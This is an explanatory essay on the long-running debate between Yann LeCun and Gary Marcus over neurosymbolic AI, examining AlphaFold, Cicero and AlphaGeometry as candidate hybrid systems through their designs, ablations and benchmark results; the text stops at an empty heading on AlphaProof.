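# LeCun's challenge to Marcus to show a working neurosymbolic system

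## What LeCun asked for and what Marcus answered

Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus have argued in public since 2017 about how to build artificial intelligence (AI). LeCun, a computer scientist, built the convolutional neural network in the late 1980s, which is still used in phone cameras and driver-assistance systems. He later spent 12 years at Facebook, now Meta, and shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Marcus, a cognitive scientist, ran experiments on how infants learn abstract rules and founded Geometric Intelligence, a machine-learning company that Uber bought. Both have been professors at New York University. LeCun wants machines to learn as much as possible for themselves, while Marcus wants to combine learning with the explicit rules of logic and ordinary programming. LeCun has challenged Marcus to offer practical alternatives instead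 of criticism.

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable settings, called weights. Gradient-based learning sets the weights by repeatedly measuring the network's error on some examples, calculating which way to change each weight to shrink the error, and adjusting it slightly. Deep learning is gradient-based learning in networks with many layers. Symbol manipulation is the older way of computing, in which a program applies explicit rules to discrete symbols, as in algebra or logic. For example, the rule for carrying a digit in long addition works on numbers of any length and gives an exact answer. A neurosymbolic (or hybrid) system combines a trained neural network with a component that manipulates symbols. LeCun and Marcus disagree partly about how loosely to use the word "neurosymbolic". They also disagree about artificial general intelligence (AGI),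 which has no agreed definition but is roughly the ability to learn and perform the full range of intellectual tasks that people can.

### The challenge of 2018

Marcus's *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*, published on 2 January 2018, listed ten problems with deep learning, including its need for large amounts of data, its opacity and its failure to extrapolate beyond its training examples. Marcus did not propose abandoning deep learning, which the paper describes as "one tool among many", and he later quoted that passage back at LeCun in *How New are Yann LeCun's "New" Ideas?* The other tools he suggested included symbol manipulation, findings from developmental psychology and work on common sense. Synced's *Gary Marcus' Deep Learning Critique Triggers Backlash* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a senior machine-learning researcher, answered that neural translation worked better than anything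 symbolic AI had ever produced. It also reports that LeCun agreed with Dietterich and put the number of Marcus's valuable recommendations at "exactly zero".

The better-known challenge came on Twitter late that year. Marcus welcomed LeCun to "the symbol-manipulating club" and dared him to say what in the paper he disagreed with. LeCun echoed Marcus's wording in his reply, saying that now that Marcus had joined the deep-learning camp, he should "stop making a career of criticizing it without proposing practical alternatives". LeCun then granted that criticism doesn't require an alternative, but said that getting credit for solving a problem does require proposing a solution.

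The posts that The Next Web reproduced from this round run from 21 to 27 November 2018, and Marcus dated the round to November and December. In them, LeCun made only a modest claim for deep learning. On 26 November he wrote that since deep learning existed and AGI did not, something was obviously missing, and that deep learning "will be part of the solution". A day later he described CherryPi, his lab's program for the video game StarCraft, as "largely rule based". So LeCun did not object to shipping a system full of hand-written rules, but he doubted that such rules would lead to general intelligence.

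Marcus had no system to show at the time. When an interviewer asked him in early 2019 for examples of symbolic methods combined with deep learning, he replied, in Synced's *AI Hasn’t Found Its Isaac Newton*, "I don't think that what I want exists in AI yet." On LeCun's terms, Marcus had offered a criticism and a direction but no solution he could take credit for.

Marcus answered later, in several writings from 2022 to 2026, none of which names all the systems he now points to. In *Deep Learning Alone Isn't Getting Us To Human-Like AI* (2022), he credited part of the power of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's predictor of protein structures, to built-in representations of molecular biology. In *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic* (2024), he cited two DeepMind mathematics systems as proof that LeCun and Hinton were wrong. He told Communications of the ACM,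 a computing magazine, that AlphaFold "is a neurosymbolic system, and it just won the Nobel Prize". In a later post on X, he counted the AI labs' use of neurosymbolic tools and harnesses as a success for his view, citing his newsletters on OpenAI's o3 model and on Anthropic's coding program Claude Code. A harness is the ordinary software around a language model that runs its calls to outside tools and feeds back the results. Marcus also points to Cicero, Meta's player of the board game Diplomacy.

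LeCun's 2018 challenge asked for "practical alternatives" and did not mention neurosymbolic systems. He later expressed doubt, on technical grounds, that combining neural networks with symbolic systems can work.

### Why rules resist gradient-based learning

LeCun, then at Meta, explained the difficulty in *Neurosymbolic AI*, an article in Communications of the ACM. He said that training a neural network "basically requires all the modules in the system to be differentiable". A differentiable function has a definite slope at every point, and gradient-based learning follows these slopes. In a post that Marcus quotes, LeCun described logic as "discrete and non differentiable".

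A small example shows the trouble. Suppose a network looks at a diagram and gives a score *s* between 0 and 1 to the statement "these two lines are parallel". A logical rule then treats the statement as true only if the score reaches one half:

*f*(*s*) = 1 if *s* ≥ 0.5, and *f*(*s*) = 0 otherwise.

Say the lines really are parallel and the network outputs 0.4. The rule gives 0, which is wrong. Raise the score to 0.41 and the rule still gives 0, wrong by exactly as much as before. The slope of *f* is zero everywhere except at 0.5, where the function jumps and has no slope at all. To find how a weight *w* affects the error *E*, the training program multiplies the slopes along the path from one to the other:

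d*E*/d*w* = d*E*/d*f* × d*f*/d*s* × d*s*/d*w*.

The middle term is zero, so the product is zero and the weight doesn't change. The calculation doesn't take into account that 0.4 was nearly right.

Engineers have three ways around this. The simplest is to keep the symbolic part out of training. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*, from November 2025, gives the example of Program-Aided Language models, in which a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained to predict text, translates a question into Python code. Python computes the answer, and the LLM puts it into words. This is tool use, in which a language model calls outside software and reads the result. No gradient has to pass through Python, but the network learns nothing from what Python did with its code.

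A reinforcement method removes that limitation by using the symbolic part to check the network's output. The network writes many candidate proofs, and a proof assistant, a program such as Lean that checks every step of a formal proof, accepts or rejects each one. Training then makes the accepted proofs more probable. Although the accept-or-reject result has no slope, the network's probability of writing a valid proof does, so a small change to the weights can raise that probability from, say, 0.1 to 0.11. LeCun describes this procedure himself in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation with the Google executive James Manyika. He notes that when the outputs are programs or proofs "you can run and check them", so the system can rate itself.

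Another option is to smooth out the jump. If the steep curve *f*(*s*) = 1/(1 + e^(−10(*s* − 0.5))) replaces the rule above, a score of 0.4 gives 0.27 and 0.41 gives 0.29, so the training program can detect an improvement. Logic tensor networks, another of Scientific American's examples, apply a similar idea to whole statements, allowing any truth value between 0 and 1. This sacrifices some of the exactness that made logic attractive. If a system handles "and" by multiplying truth values, ten statements that are each 0.9 true make a conjunction that is only 0.35 true.

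LeCun's objection therefore rules out only one hybrid design, in which gradients must flow directly through hard rules, and Marcus has a point when he calls the objection "a failure of imagination". There is also evidence that building a hybrid can be worth the effort. Jiayuan Mao, a robotics researcher trained at MIT, used a neural network to recognise objects and a symbolic algorithm to answer questions about how they relate, such as whether the rubber object is behind the green one. She told Scientific American that a pure neural network would need 700,000 examples to reach 99% accuracy on the task. Her system needed a tenth as many, and reached 92% with a hundredth as many.

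### Whether a network can learn the rules instead

In 2022 LeCun and Jacob Browning, a philosopher in his lab, published *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence* in the magazine *Noema*. They granted that human-like AI has to manipulate symbols, and shifted the argument to whether programmers must build that ability in or a network can learn it. They favoured learning, arguing that people are not born with symbols in their heads. Words, maps and numerals, in their view, are cultural inventions that each child acquires through a general capacity to learn. They argued that a network that sees enough examples of symbols in use could acquire them too, and that it should be judged by whether it uses them correctly, regardless of how it works inside.

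Browning and LeCun admitted that the networks of 2022 did this unreliably. DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, could draw a bespectacled philosopher in a tropical shirt, but when asked for a beagle in a pink harness chasing a squirrel, it sometimes drew a pink beagle or put the harness on the squirrel. They thought these failures resembled problems that neural networks had overcome before. They also thought that a fixed symbolic module would create a bottleneck for all reasoning and sacrifice the networks' ability to find solutions that no programmer would have devised. Researchers had tried hybrids since the 1980s, and these "have not proven to be a silver bullet", they wrote, but they said people should keep trying them.

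Marcus replied in the same magazine that Browning and LeCun had confused how a system develops with how it computes once it exists. He argued that a network that learned to manipulate symbols would still be manipulating symbols, and that "a learned hybrid is still a hybrid." The distinction is sound, but Marcus's use of it makes his position hard to prove wrong. If a network that learns to follow rules through gradient-based learning alone counts as a hybrid, then the complete success of LeCun's programme would also count as a success for Marcus. LeCun's challenge therefore has a clear answer only where somebody deliberately built a symbolic component into the system.

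Marcus also called the essay a retreat, and there was published evidence for this. In 2015 LeCun, Bengio and Hinton had ended a review article in *Nature* by calling for new paradigms "to replace rule-based manipulation of symbolic expressions". Seven years later LeCun was calling symbol manipulation necessary, though he still did not support building it in.

On whether a network could learn to manipulate symbols, Marcus wrote "Of course it could," but he thought it unlikely without something suitable built in from the start. He had tested simple three-layer networks for his book *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) and found that they failed to learn several aspects of symbol manipulation. Infants in his lab had extended abstract patterns to examples they had never met. He argued that LeCun's own convolutional network learns efficiently because LeCun built a constraint into it, and he asked why building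 in symbols should be any less acceptable. He also noted that Minerva, then the state-of-the-art language model for mathematics, still struggled to multiply four-digit numbers.

The Minerva example is out of date. By October 2026 LeCun, a critic of language models, was saying that they excel at programming and mathematics, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). *Whither Symbols?* (2025) collects signs that modern networks have three properties psychologists traditionally took as evidence of symbol processing in people: combining familiar parts in new ways, as in a picture of a teddy bear on a skateboard in Times Square; coining words absent from the training data, such as "Brazilianisms"; and favouring a general rule over a list of memorised cases. This evidence makes learned symbol use far more plausible than it looked in 2022. It weakens Marcus's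 argument from efficiency less, because a network may still need an enormous number of examples to learn what a built-in rule supplies at once, and Mao's figures support this.

### LeCun's own alternative

However, LeCun does not defend scaling, which means improving a model by adding data, computing power and parameters (its weights) without changing the basic design. Browning and LeCun wrote in 2022 that "you can't build human-like intelligence just by scaling up". In late 2025 he told Mark Zuckerberg that he was leaving Meta, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026). He now chairs Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI Labs), a company trying a different approach. Its investors put in $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026).

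AMI is building world models. A world model is an internal representation that a system uses to predict the next state of the world from its current state and an action. With one, a machine can plan by searching for a series of actions whose predicted result matches its goal. LeCun told Manyika that a pure language model does no such search. It produces one token (a word or piece of a word) after another, and it can suddenly "look totally stupid" when a question is too far from its training.

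He also thinks the method behind language models transfers poorly to the physical world. A model can assign a probability to every possible next word because the vocabulary is finite, but nobody knows how to do this for every possible next frame of a video. LeCun's solution is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One network, the encoder, turns the input into an abstract representation that leaves out unpredictable detail, and another predicts the next representation instead of the next image. He compares this to the gas law *PV* = *nRT*, which predicts pressure from temperature without tracking every molecule's position. Designers have to prevent "collapse," a known difficulty in which the encoder makes prediction trivial by producing the same output for every input.

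LeCun has remained just as critical of language models as they have improved. In Seoul in October 2026, he said that a teenager learns to drive with a few hours of practice, while no company has a car that can drive itself everywhere. At the end of November he was still arguing that training on text alone will never produce human-level intelligence, according to IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026).

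Marcus also wants world models, as he said in *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), but he means something different by the term than LeCun does. In *Marcus weighs in (mostly) for LeCun* (January 2026), he wrote that a world model needs explicit, structured, directly retrievable knowledge of time, space, causality, people and objects, because formal reasoning requires it. He complained that LeCun has instead built "just another opaque, uninterpretable neural network".

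Later that month the company Logical Intelligence named LeCun founding chair of its technical research board. In *Yann LeCun, longtime critic of neurosymbolic approaches, changes teams*, Marcus announced that LeCun's "180 is now complete", since Logical Intelligence "sounds like a neurosymbolic AI company". The company's own description of its work fits that label poorly. Its main model, Kona, assigns each attempted solution a number called an energy, which is low when the attempt satisfies the constraints of the problem and high when it breaks them. In sudoku, the subject of the company's first public demonstration, a row with two sevens should get a high energy. Kona then revises the attempt to lower its energy, working in a continuous space where gradients can guide the revision. Logical Intelligence's *Energy-Based Models for Reasoning, LLMs for the Interface* (2026) attributes the weaknesses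 of language models to their reliance on discrete tokens, an objection LeCun had earlier made to logic.

LeCun has joined Logical Intelligence, a firm that sells a hybrid system, without changing his view of how machines should reason. He said in the company's announcement that his opinion had "always been that true reasoning should be formulated as an optimization problem". During his Meta years, he told Communications of the ACM that deep-learning systems should reason, probably by satisfying constraints, and did not need a special mechanism for symbols. "You can call this neurosymbolic if you want," he said. Marcus has a stronger case with the company's other product, Aleph, which coordinates Kona, language models and other tools. Aleph produces proofs that a machine can check, and a proof checker applies explicit rules to symbols.

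### Three claims and three questions

Since LeCun and Marcus both reject scaling as a sufficient method, evidence against it does not settle anything between them. Three claims are in play:

1. Language models will reach general intelligence if developers scale them up far enough. LeCun says that many people in AI believe this. He and Marcus do not.
2. Networks trained by gradients will get there, but only with some new design. This is LeCun's position.
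3. General intelligence needs an explicit symbolic component. This is Marcus's position: "There can be no path to AGI without neurosymbolic AI," he wrote in 2024.

When a language model fails at a task, the failure counts against people who believe in scaling, but not against LeCun. A working hybrid is the practical alternative LeCun asked for in 2018, but it doesn't establish that the symbolic part is necessary, because a network might have learned to do the same job. Determining whether the symbolic part is necessary requires looking inside each system.

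In October 2019 OpenAI presented a robot hand that solved a Rubik's Cube. According to *A Smoldering Conflict Flares*, Marcus pointed out that a conventional program, Kociemba's algorithm, had computed the solution, while others answered that the robot could have learned to do this with more training.

The first test of a hybrid system is whether some component applies explicit rules to symbols, as one in the robot hand plainly does. This rules out a definition so wide that any network counts as a hybrid because it runs on ordinary computer code.

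An ablation is an experiment in which engineers remove a component from a system to see what is lost. Without Kociemba's algorithm, the hand could still turn the faces of the cube, but it would have no way to select which ones to turn. Engineers would have to build a network to find out whether it could have learned to select the moves instead.

Another question is whether people built the component by hand for a single task. Kociemba's algorithm, for example, only solves Rubik's Cubes. A component like that can make a system work very well while offering little guidance on how to build a mind that must handle tasks its designers never thought of.

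## AlphaFold and Cicero

AlphaFold has no symbolic part as easy to identify as Kociemba's algorithm in the robot hand. Marcus called it neurosymbolic in Hoffmann's interview *‘Not on the Best Path’* and in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, his essay on Claude Code, but didn't say in either which part is symbolic. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold. The prize is strong evidence that AlphaFold is practical, but it rewarded accurate predictions and isn't evidence of which part of the program made them accurate.

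### From a sequence to a structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape. Working out one shape in the laboratory can take years. By 2021 experimenters had determined the shapes of about 100,000 proteins, while biologists knew billions of amino acid sequences. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) described AlphaFold 2, which predicts a protein's shape from its sequence.

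AlphaFold first uses conventional programs to search databases for related proteins and line up their sequences in a table, called a multiple sequence alignment, with one row per protein and one column per position in the chain. If mutations at position 20 tend to come with mutations at position 85, the two positions probably touch in the folded protein. When similar proteins have known shapes, the programs also fetch a few of those shapes, called templates.

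A neural network of 48 blocks, the Evoformer, then processes this material. It uses attention, which lets each entry in a table draw on other entries, with learned weights controlling how much. The Evoformer keeps one table for the alignment and another with an entry for every pair of positions in the chain, and each block updates each table using the other.

The designers built some geometry into the table of pairs. Distances in space obey the triangle inequality. If position *i* is 5 ångströms from *k*, and *k* is 6 from *j*, then *i* and *j* cannot be more than 11 apart. (An ångström, or Å, is a ten-billionth of a metre.) What the network records about one pair should therefore depend on the pairs that complete a triangle with it. In an operation called triangle multiplication, the network calculates

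Σ*ₖ* *a*(*i*,*k*) × *b*(*j*,*k*)

and uses the sum to update its entry for *i* and *j*. The numbers *a* and *b* come from the table of pairs by way of learned weights.

The structure module then treats each amino acid as a free-floating rigid piece. All the pieces start at the same point, and the module moves and rotates them over several rounds. Its attention mechanism accounts for their positions in space and gives the same result however the whole protein is rotated. AlphaFold 2 then feeds its output back through the entire network up to three more times, a step called recycling. Finally, a conventional physics program "relaxes" the predicted shape, shifting the atoms to lower their energy, which it calculates from equations for chemical forces.

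In 2020 DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2 in CASP14, a blind competition to predict protein structures that experimenters had solved but not yet released. AlphaFold 2's median backbone error was 0.96 Å, less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 Å), while the next best entry's was 2.8 Å.

### Built-in assumptions and symbolic components

Two parts of AlphaFold 2 come close to passing the first test, which asks for explicit rules applied to symbols. The database search is an ordinary program that compares strings of letters, and the relaxation follows equations that people wrote. But neither works out how the protein folds. The search retrieves evidence for the network to interpret, and the relaxation corrects impossible bonds, which Jumper and colleagues found did not make the predictions more accurate. When Marcus discussed AlphaFold 2 in 2022, he credited its built-in representations of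 molecular biology, so he seems to have based his label on the knowledge designed into the network.

That knowledge is a built-in assumption, which makes some patterns easier for a network to learn than others. A symbolic component would instead carry out a stated rule every time, regardless of what training did to the weights. For example, a symbolic program could reject any three distances that break the triangle inequality. AlphaFold 2 contains no such rule. Its wiring lets the three entries influence one another, and training determines how. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist who reviewed the paper, wrote in *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper* (2021) that geometric constraints "need not be realized literally". Neighbouring amino acids must stay bonded, but the structure module often pulls the chain apart while it works so that it can adjust each piece separately.

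The structure module's treatment of rotation is stricter because it holds exactly for any weights. LeCun's convolutional network has a similar exact property: shifting a pattern in the image shifts the network's response to it. If such a property made a network neurosymbolic, LeCun would have been building neurosymbolic systems since the 1980s. AlphaFold 2 supports Marcus's case for innate structure much better than his case for symbols. Jumper and colleagues say that the built-in geometry let the network learn far more efficiently from a limited number of known structures.

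The ablations suggest that no single geometric component was essential. Jumper and colleagues found that versions trained with only triangle multiplication, or only a related operation called triangle attention, predicted structures with high accuracy, though using both worked better. Removing the structure module's special attention mechanism barely changed performance as long as recycling stayed on, which AlQuraishi called the "most mind-blowing aspect of the paper".

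Retrieval mattered more for some proteins than for others. Leaving out one of two large sequence databases lowered accuracy by an average of 0.4 or 0.7 points on a 100-point scale, depending on the database, while leaving out both lowered it by 6.1. Accuracy barely changed for most proteins but fell by more than 20 points for a few. It also fell substantially when the search found fewer than about 30 related sequences.

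### Later protein models

DeepMind removed much of AlphaFold 2's built-in geometry in AlphaFold 3. In *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) replaced the structure module with a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators. It starts with atoms in random positions and removes the noise step by step, without using rigid pieces or treating rotation specially. The team also dropped the penalties that had trained AlphaFold 2 to respect chemical geometry and cut the processing of alignments to four small blocks, but left the triangle operations largely unchanged.

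AlphaFold 3 predicted single proteins and protein complexes more accurately than AlphaFold-Multimer, the earlier version for complexes. It also handled DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. The team changed many things at once, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the old geometry, which may well have helped AlphaFold 2. But high accuracy evidently did not depend on most of it. Abramson and colleagues had already found that removing most of the complexity from AlphaFold 2's structure module had only a modest effect.

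The simpler design does make errors that a rule could catch. Many molecules come in left- and right-handed forms, and in a test on small molecules bound to proteins, AlphaFold 3 got the handedness wrong 4.4% of the time. It also sometimes places atoms on top of each other, and it can predict orderly structure where a protein has none. The team addressed the first two problems partly by generating several candidates and ranking them with a formula that explicitly penalises wrong handedness and overlapping atoms. That explicit check is a small point in Marcus's favour, although the 4.4% error rate remained even with it in place.

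Wang, Lu and colleagues at Apple (2025) asked in *SimpleFold* whether a protein model needs special architecture. Their model uses standard transformer blocks, the general-purpose design behind language models, without alignments, a table of pairs or triangle operations. It gets its information about the sequence from a separate language model trained on proteins, and it learns about rotation from randomly rotated training examples. The table compares the largest version of SimpleFold with AlphaFold 2 and with ESMFold, which keeps the table of pairs but doesn't use alignments. The scores are mean TM-scores, which measure overall similarity to the true structure from 0 to 1.

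| Model | Alignments | Table of pairs | CAMEO22 (easier test) | CASP14 (harder test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | Yes | Yes | 0.863 | 0.845 |
| ESMFold | No | Yes | 0.853 | 0.701 |
| SimpleFold | No | No | 0.837 | 0.720 |

On the harder test, both models without alignments fall well behind AlphaFold 2, and SimpleFold slightly beats ESMFold. This suggests that AlphaFold 2's lead there comes more from the retrieved sequences than from the geometry. Scale also helped. SimpleFold's CASP14 score rose from 0.611 to 0.720 when Wang and colleagues increased it from 100 million to 3 billion parameters. However, SimpleFold learned from about nine million structures predicted by earlier models, including AlphaFold, and only about 160,000 determined by experiment, so it may have gained some of the benefit of AlphaFold's geometry through that data. SimpleFold also takes the local shape of each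 amino acid from a rule-based chemistry program.

Other engineers still find the triangles useful. *Triangle Multiplication Is All You Need For Biomolecular Structure Representations* (2025) presents Pairmixer, a faster version of AlphaFold 3's main network. Pairmixer drops triangle attention but keeps triangle multiplication, to preserve reasoning about geometric relations among three or more positions.

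In his 2026 conversation with Manyika, LeCun said that the models that work well for proteins are "really specialized", and he hoped for more generic ones. He is right about AlphaFold on the third test, whether people built the component for a single task. Its table of evolutionary relatives, which is very useful for folding proteins, is no use for a task like planning a journey.

### How Cicero plans and talks

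Cicero contains something much closer to Kociemba's algorithm. It plays Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players command armies and fleets on a map of Europe and try to capture a majority of the supply centres. Before each turn the players negotiate privately in pairs, and then all move at once. One player's unit can support another's, so alliances matter, but no promise is binding. Meta built Cicero from a language model, a planner and a set of message filters (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, 2022).

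The language model has 2.7 billion parameters. The team trained it further on 12.9 million messages from 40,408 online games, labelling each message with an "intent", meaning the moves that the sender and the recipient would probably make if the conversation stopped there. During a game the planner supplies the intent and the model writes a message that fits it. For example, a plan to enter Bulgaria with the other player's help might produce "Could you support me into BUL in return?"

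In an ablation testing this control, experts judged messages that the model wrote for 126 game situations. When the model received neither the state of the board nor an intent, 62% of its messages were consistent with the board and 76% with the plan. When it received both, 87% were consistent with the board and 93% with the plan, and the share that experts rated as high quality rose from 21% to 37%.

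To choose moves, the planner first predicts what the other players will do. It gives each possible action *a* a probability

*p*(*a*) ∝ τ(*a*) × exp(*Q*(*a*)/λ).

Here τ(*a*) is the probability that a person would choose the action, according to a network that imitates human players and takes the conversation into account. *Q*(*a*) is the action's expected value to the player, which comes from a network trained on games the program played against itself. The number λ controls how closely the prediction follows human habit. The symbol ∝ means the planner divides the results by their total so the probabilities add up to 1.

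Suppose a player has two options. People choose the first with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.2, but the first has a value of 0 and the second a value of 1. With λ = 1, the first has a weight of 0.8 × *e*⁰ = 0.8 and the second has a weight of 0.2 × *e*¹ ≈ 0.54. Dividing by the total gives probabilities of about 0.60 and 0.40. With λ = 0.25, the second weight becomes 0.2 × *e*⁴ ≈ 10.9, and the probabilities become about 0.07 and 0.93. Lowering λ therefore shifts the prediction from what people usually choose toward the option with the highest value.

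The value of a move depends on what everyone else does, so the planner repeats the calculation many times and averages the results. It then chooses Cicero's own action by maximising *Q*(*a*) + λ log τ(*a*), with λ set to only 0.003. In the example above, human habit would change Cicero's choice only if the second option's advantage were smaller than about 0.004.

In one example, Cicero was playing France and offered England a truce, and its next move depended on England's reply. When England agreed, the planner put the chance of an English retreat at 85%, and Cicero pulled back its fleet. When England's reply was hostile, Cicero predicted an English attack with about 90% probability and attacked first. When England agreed but asked France to abandon two territories, Cicero withdrew the fleet but left its armies in place, because the planner rated the full proposal as too dangerous.

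Filters then check each message before Cicero sends it. Sixteen classifiers screen for nonsense, and in a small test they caught 83% of it. Other filters remove messages that contradict the plan or that would lower Cicero's expected result, such as by telling an enemy where Cicero is about to attack.

### What Cicero's success shows

Meta entered Cicero anonymously in 40 games of an online league between August and October 2022. These were "blitz" games, with five minutes for each round of negotiation. Cicero's average score was 25.8%, against 12.4% for its 82 human opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game.

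Cicero passes the first test. Its planner is a hand-written procedure that applies a fixed formula to discrete orders, such as an order for the North Sea fleet to support an attack on Holland. Neural networks supply the numbers in the formula. LeCun's objection about gradients does not apply, because the team trained the networks during self-play to match the planner's output, so no gradient had to pass through the planner.

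The evidence that Cicero needs the planner is less direct, since the 40 games do not separate the planner's contribution from the language model's. Bakhtin and colleagues report that pure imitation of human players is brittle, because a network can pick up accidental links between what people say and what they do. One program trained purely by self-play was superhuman in two-player versions of the game but did poorly with several human players, whose conventions it had not learned. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* introduced the planner's method for a version of the game without conversation. The method pulls reward-seeking play towards human play.

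Marcus and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, responded within days in an essay that Communications of the ACM republished. They called the results "genuinely impressive" and attributed them to hand-crafted modules and data rather than sheer size. They claimed only that "some aspects of Cicero use a neurosymbolic approach", such as the link between messages and symbolic descriptions of moves and the built-in treatment of lying.

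They also acknowledged that Cicero was narrow. They guessed that a new map or slightly different rules would mean retraining it almost from scratch. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go and chess, could adapt to a larger Go board with little human work because it learns entirely by playing itself. After such a change, Cicero's designers would have to wait for people to play another 125,000 games. On the third test, Marcus and Davis gave much the same verdict on Cicero that LeCun later gave on protein models.

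LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist when Cicero appeared, so his employer had built one of the hybrids that Marcus now cites against him. The two did not quarrel over it, and in *Some things @GaryMarcus might say*, Marcus wrote that they would agree Cicero deserved more attention, partly because it could plan. Marcus could cite its discrete orders and hand-built modules in support of his position, while LeCun, who thinks that reasoning should take the form of optimisation, could cite the way Cicero picks its move by maximising a number.

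General language models can now attempt Diplomacy without a purpose-built planner. *Democratizing Diplomacy*, by Duffy, Paech and colleagues, describes a harness that presents the game as text, so any off-the-shelf model can negotiate and give orders without special training. If such a model did as well as Cicero against human players, that would be good evidence that a network can learn to do what Cicero's planner does, although ordinary software would still track the board and apply the rules.

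## AlphaGeometry and mathematics with and without a symbolic engine

AlphaGeometry is Marcus's best example because DeepMind's own researchers called it neurosymbolic, whereas Marcus applied that word to AlphaFold himself. In *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024) described "a neuro-symbolic system" that proves theorems in plane geometry. They tested it on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians.

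### How AlphaGeometry works

The symbolic part is a deduction engine. It starts from the facts in a problem and applies rules of the form "if these statements are true, so is this one" until it reaches the goal or nothing new follows. It also does algebra with angles, lengths and ratios. For instance, it can derive *b* = *d* from *a* − *b* = *b* − *c* and *d* − *c* = *a* − *d*, because the first equation makes *a* + *c* equal to 2*b* and the second makes it equal to 2*d*.

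The engine reasons only about points already in the diagram, and many proofs need an extra one. Trinh and colleagues illustrate this with a triangle *ABC* in which *AB* = *AC*. The task is to prove that the angles at *B* and *C* are equal. The engine runs out of deductions before it gets there. A language model then suggests adding a point *D*, the midpoint of *BC*, and the engine tries again:

1. *AB* = *AC*, from the problem.
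2. *BD* = *DC*, because *D* is the midpoint.
3. *AD* is a side of both small triangles, *ABD* and *ACD*, so the two have three matching sides and are congruent.
4. Their angles at *B* and *C* are therefore equal. Since *D* lies on *BC*, these are also the angles of the original triangle.

Harder problems take more rounds. One from the 2015 Olympiad needed three extra points. A useless suggestion from the language model wastes time but doesn't produce a false proof, because only the engine draws conclusions.

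The engine also produced the model's training data. Trinh and colleagues generated nearly a billion random sets of starting facts and had the engine deduce everything it could from each. For every conclusion, a program traced which facts the proof had used. Some proofs used points that weren't needed to state the conclusion. In one example, the engine proved that line *HA* is perpendicular to *BC* using two points, *D* and *E*, that aren't needed to define either line. The researchers moved such points from the problem to the proof so that the model would learn to add them itself. After removing duplicates, they had 100 million theorems with proofs, about 9 million of which included added points.

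The model therefore learned without human proofs. The engine was not part of the training process, so LeCun's objection about passing gradients through rules does not apply.

### Which half does the work

The test set had 30 Olympiad problems from 2000 or later, all expressible in the engine's language. AlphaGeometry solved 25. The engine alone solved 14, and the engine with hand-written heuristics for adding points solved 18. GPT-4, OpenAI's general-purpose language model at the time, solved none when it wrote the proofs itself. When it suggested points to the engine, the two together solved 15, only one more than the engine alone.

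So the specially trained model made a large difference. Part of its skill came from training on proofs by pure deduction, which far outnumbered the proofs with added points. A version trained only on proofs with added points solved 21 problems. A model seems to choose points better when it has learned what the engine can do with them.

Later work on the same 30 problems makes the neural network look less necessary. Wu's method, a symbolic technique from the 1970s, turns a geometry problem into polynomial equations. In the example above, with *B* at (0, 0), *C* at (*c*, 0) and *A* at (*x*, *y*), the condition *AB* = *AC* becomes *x*² + *y*² = (*x* − *c*)² + *y*², which gives *c* = 2*x*. The tangent of the angle at *B* is *y*/*x*, and the tangent at *C* is *y*/(*c* − *x*), which is also *y*/*x*. This proves that the angles are equal without constructing a midpoint.

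Trinh and colleagues had reported that Wu's method solved 10 problems. Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, found that it solves 15, including two that AlphaGeometry had not solved. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) introduced HAGeo, a program with no neural network that combines a deduction engine with better heuristics for adding points. Even adding points at random did as well as AlphaGeometry.

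| Method | Neural network? | Problems solved (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | Yes | 0 |
| AlphaGeometry's engine alone | No | 14 |
| Engine with GPT-4's suggestions | Yes | 15 |
| Wu's method (Sinha and colleagues) | No | 15 |
| Engine with hand-written heuristics | No | 18 |
| Wu's method with other symbolic methods (Sinha and colleagues) | No | 21 |
| AlphaGeometry | Yes | 25 |
| Deduction with random points (HAGeo study) | No | 25 |
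| AlphaGeometry with Wu's method (Sinha and colleagues) | Yes | 27 |
| HAGeo | No | 28 |

These results are good evidence for symbol manipulation in geometry, but they weaken the argument that AlphaGeometry proves neural and symbolic methods need each other, because engineers managed to replace the neural part. However, thirty problems is a small test, and the problems had been public for almost two years when HAGeo appeared.

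DeepMind meanwhile improved the hybrid. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (2025) reports that the new version solves 84% of all IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, compared with 54% for the original. Both percentages count problems that the original version's language could not express.

AlphaGeometry easily passes the first test of a hybrid, since its engine only applies explicit rules to symbols. It does worse on whether people built the component for a single task, because the original engine's language cannot express problems about geometric inequalities or algebra. Trinh and colleagues thought their recipe could work in other fields, but each field would need its own engine, and building one takes "deep domain expertise".

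### AlphaProof and the 2024 Olympiad

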